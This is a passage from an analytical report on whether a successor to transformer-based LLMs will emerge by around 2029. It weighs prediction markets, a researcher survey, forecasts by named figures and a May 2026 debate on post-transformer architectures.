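The agreement is probably a coincidence. Six people had traded 155 units of play money on the question, and Manifold gives 1,000 units to anyone who opens an account, so one new user could have moved the price almost anywhere. The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also doubtful, because a design that nobody has yet tested at scale could hardly become dominant in 2027 but might by 2029.

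The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Traders in one market gave a 63% chance that the best model will be transformer-like, which leaves 37% for something else, even though the definition was broad enough to count hybrids as transformer-like. Six months later, traders in another market gave only a 15% chance that transformers would lose their dominance by the same date. The two figures could be consistent, because one exceptional model could lead without displacing transformers in general. A more likely explanation is that neither market had enough traders to correct a bad price.

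Several of the leading open-weight models are now hybrids. Kimi K3, which came out in July, plainly combines attention with something else. The 27% might therefore look low, but the person who wrote the question must also decide whether K3 is "significantly better" than earlier LLMs in some important way, which is a matter of opinion. One trader, apparently a bot since its account is marked with a robot symbol, had bought "yes" at 22% and estimated the true chance at about 35%, citing Mamba-3 and Nvidia's hybrids.

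The AGI question has the most precise rule for hybrids. It counts linear attention as attention but counts state-space layers such as Mamba as an alternative. Kimi K3's fixed-state layers descend from linear attention, so K3 would presumably count as a transformer, while a model with the same share of Mamba layers might not, even though both kinds of layer have a fixed state. Where the architecture is unclear, the answer depends on the developer's own description, which marketing could influence.

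### What a survey of researchers found about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. People who expect the end of LLMs often cite this number.

AAAI asked whether scaling up "current AI approaches" would be enough for AGI, so the answers do not predict a successor to LLMs. AGI is a much higher bar than being useful or the best available. A researcher could expect LLMs to fall short of AGI and also expect nothing better before 2040. The question had no deadline, and "current AI approaches" covers more than the transformer. Someone who thinks LLMs need a better memory, or need to keep learning after release, would also have answered "unlikely", even if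 both could be added to a transformer.

Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* had nine traders in May 2026. They gave a 7% chance to transformers being sufficient, 50% to breakthroughs that build on transformers, 5% to another kind of large foundation model such as Mamba or diffusion, and 38% to a change of paradigm such as JEPA.

So 93% went to answers in which transformers alone are not enough, and more than half of that went to an answer that keeps them at the centre. If AAAI's sceptics were split in the same proportions, about 35% of all its respondents would expect a departure from the transformer. This figure is only an illustration, because nine traders can't represent hundreds of researchers and "before AGI" may mean long after 2029.

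In the last two answers, traders rated a different learning method more than seven times as likely as a full replacement that remains a conventional foundation model. Investors in neolabs have made a similar choice. The controlled experiments give little support for this ranking. Fixed-state models at least match transformers on many language tests. JEPA and similar methods have hardly been compared with LLMs, so it is easier to see them as a large breakthrough.

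### Altman's bet and Marcus's reading of it

*The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that Sam Altman spoke to a room of students about AI architecture in March 2026. He said that if he were doing research, he would use AI to help him look for a "mega breakthrough" in architecture as large as the step from LSTMs to transformers.

That comparison is imprecise, because estimates of the step by Ho's and Gundlach's teams range from about 7-fold to 352-fold in compute. Altman gave no date and did not claim that OpenAI had found such a design.

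Marcus presented the remark as a concession that AGI needs major breakthroughs beyond scaling. He contrasted it with Altman's statement 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as it's usually understood". He also cited Elon Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right" and Mark Zuckerberg's delay of a Meta model, and concluded that insiders were losing faith in pure scaling.

The words Marcus quotes don't go that far. Altman bet that a better architecture exists, not that AGI requires one. He could believe both that the known route leads to AGI and that a cheaper one remains to be found. Musk's admission may have nothing to do with transformers, since a company can be badly built even if its models use a good architecture, and a model can be delayed for many reasons. Marcus has argued since 2022 that scaling won't lead to AGI, so he had good reason to welcome anyone who seemed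 to agree.

His reading has some support, because Altman leads the company with the most to lose if investors decide that larger transformers are not enough. But telling students to use AI to find the next architecture also helps OpenAI. It promotes AI as a research tool, and a company that spends billions on research benefits when people believe there is a major discovery to make.

Three months later, OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer to lead architecture research, which is better evidence than the speech. 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) interprets this as one of the transformer's founders joining the search for what comes next. In 2024, Google had paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from Shazeer's start-up, Character.AI, and bring him and part of its team back. Altman wrote that he had waited ten years to work with him. But the hire would be worthwhile even if it only led to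 a somewhat cheaper transformer.

### Individual predictions and how they have done

The table lists well-known predictions by date. Their definitions of "new" differ, so the last column gives each one's score under its own definition.

| Person or work | Date | Prediction | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | January 2018 | A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning | 2023–2027 | Disputed |
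| Sasha Rush | October 2022 | The transformer will probably still lead, and he will lose his bet | January 2027 | Very likely right on the broad reading |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | January 2025 | A new paradigm will displace LLMs in three to five years | 2028–2030 | Not due |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario | April 2025 | Leading systems will reason in internal states instead of text | March 2027 | Not due; small puzzle-solving models already do so |
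| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI | October 2025 | In ten years, AI will still be large neural networks trained by gradient descent | 2035 | Not due |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as people do will take 5 to 20 years | 2030–2045 | Not due |
| Jerry Tworek, Core Automation | January 2026 | The transformer is not the last technology for all of machine learning | None | Cannot be scored |
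| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Undated | AGI probably needs one or two more breakthroughs, with large foundation models as a key part | None | Cannot be scored |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | March 2026 | Another architecture as important as the transformer remains to be found | None | Cannot be scored |

Even a prediction with dates can be hard to judge. Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would arrive by the end of 2027. At the start of 2024 he counted LLMs such as ChatGPT, the technology that people now want to replace, as that next big thing, which would make him right. But LLMs are deep learning, so on a strict reading his prediction is still open.

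LeCun has made the clearest forecast that a successor to LLMs will arrive by 2029. He predicted that within five years hardly anybody would use LLMs as the central part of an AI system. Twenty-one months later, LLMs remain central to the products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so nearly all of that change would have to happen in the remaining three years or so. He expects a different learning method to replace LLMs, but the JEPA models he favors contain transformer layers, so transformers could remain in use even if he is right.

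Yann LeCun made this prediction while he was still at Meta, before he had a financial interest in the alternative, which his company AMI Labs now sells. But by then he had already spent years working on JEPA.

Tworek's view carries more weight than a lifelong sceptic's because he changed his mind. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) describes him as a former "reinforcement learning maximalist" at OpenAI who believed, after GPT-3 and GPT-4, that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece. He then led work on the reasoning models that tested this belief, and now thinks that reinforcement learning has not led to AGI. He knows more than almost anyone about what those models can't do, but he can't infer from that how long a replacement will take.

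Hassabis accepts much of the same criticism but draws a milder conclusion. In the clip that Manifold's question cites, he expects that continual learning, better memory or long-term planning will need one or two breakthroughs, but he rejects the claim that LLMs are a dead end. Google could add such a breakthrough to Gemini, so his forecast fits partial replacement best. He runs the laboratory that makes Gemini, which gives him a reason to defend LLMs.

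Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research with much larger computers. The transformer was invented during the first age of research, which gives some reason to expect more discoveries now. But his estimated range starts just after 2029, so it doesn't support the claim that a successor is imminent.

The news site Transformer observes that scaling has kept working so well that there is little hard evidence it will soon stop. Critics of scaling believe that human minds have some basic ingredient that LLMs lack. They may be right, but that would be little help in predicting when a better algorithm will arrive.

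The people in the table are also not a fair sample of expert opinion, because researchers who doubt LLMs have more reason to make public predictions. A researcher who thinks LLMs are sufficient has little reason to resign and give interviews about it, while one who resigns over doubts about them has to explain the decision to investors. The AAAI figure is not a substitute for an unbiased survey, which would ask a broad group of researchers for the probability that a model without transformer layers will lead a specified set of benchmarks on a specified date.

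### The debate of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the neolab Pathway held a public debate in San Francisco. *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026), Pathway's event notice, billed it as a tongue-in-cheek boxing match in which the audience's applause, measured by a "clapometer", would decide the winner. The notice also promoted the event with a Wall Street Journal prediction about post-transformer models in 2026.

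Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's eight inventors, was the headline speaker. Pathway listed its own Adrian Kosowski, Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI and Llion Jones of Sakana AI, another of the inventors, on the post-transformer side. The verdict has no value as a forecast, because three of the speakers were declared challengers, Pathway was both host and contestant, and the result was measured by applause. The speakers' wider work is more informative, because each has put a different case into practice.

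Kaiser helped build OpenAI's reasoning models, which are probably the best argument for the transformer. They improved greatly at mathematics and programming because OpenAI changed the training and let the models take more steps, while the network stayed a transformer. Each such advance makes a replacement less urgent. It also raises the standard for a replacement, since a new design now has to work with reinforcement learning as well as predict text.

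Jones bases his case more on research habits than on any particular design. At a conference in October 2025, he argued that the influx of money and talent into AI had narrowed the research, because people under pressure choose safe projects. He compared the many small improvements to transformers with the years researchers spent refining recurrent networks just before the transformer made that work obsolete.

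If he is right, more investment could delay a successor to large language models rather than hasten it. *A narrowing of AI research?* partly supports his view, at least for companies. But investment has also paid for the neolabs, including his own company, and for the large computers needed to test a new design. The comparison with recurrent networks is more useful as a warning than as a prediction, because researchers can spend a long time refining a design whether or not something eventually replaces it.

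Lechner has a more practical aim, which is to run capable models on phones, cars and other devices with little memory. Liquid AI's LFM2 models, from 2025, use short filters over nearby tokens in ten of 16 layers and attention in the other six. A company could call this design "post-transformer", though Raschka could reasonably call it a modified transformer. This report counts it as partial replacement, so one of the three challengers was already selling models that still rely partly on attention.

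Kosowski's position is the most radical. Pathway released its first brain-inspired design, Dragon Hatchling, in 2025. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* explains that the design imitates how connections between neurons strengthen during learning. Pathway aims to build a model that stores its memory in those connections and reasons without writing every step as text. This approach addresses real weaknesses of LLMs, but resembling the brain is not itself evidence that a design will work at scale.

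Kosowski, Lechner and Jones help run companies that gain if customers and investors lose confidence in ordinary transformers. Kaiser stood to gain something whichever side was right, so his view is the hardest of the four to predict from his interests. His career is closely tied to the transformer and to OpenAI, but he was also a private investor in Pathway's $10 million round of December 2024.

Three months after the debate, Pathway published its results for BDH-CQ. Live Science reports that a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, scored slightly higher than BDH-CQ on ARC-AGI-1 at about 11 times the cost. This comparison is fairer than the one with Gemini because the scores are close, although Luna, like Gemini, is a general-purpose model.

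Pathway's scientists say the results imply that the model's abilities could grow considerably with more parameters. They could test this by training a language model with several billion parameters and comparing it with a transformer trained on the same text. Pathway could afford this even with its modest funding.
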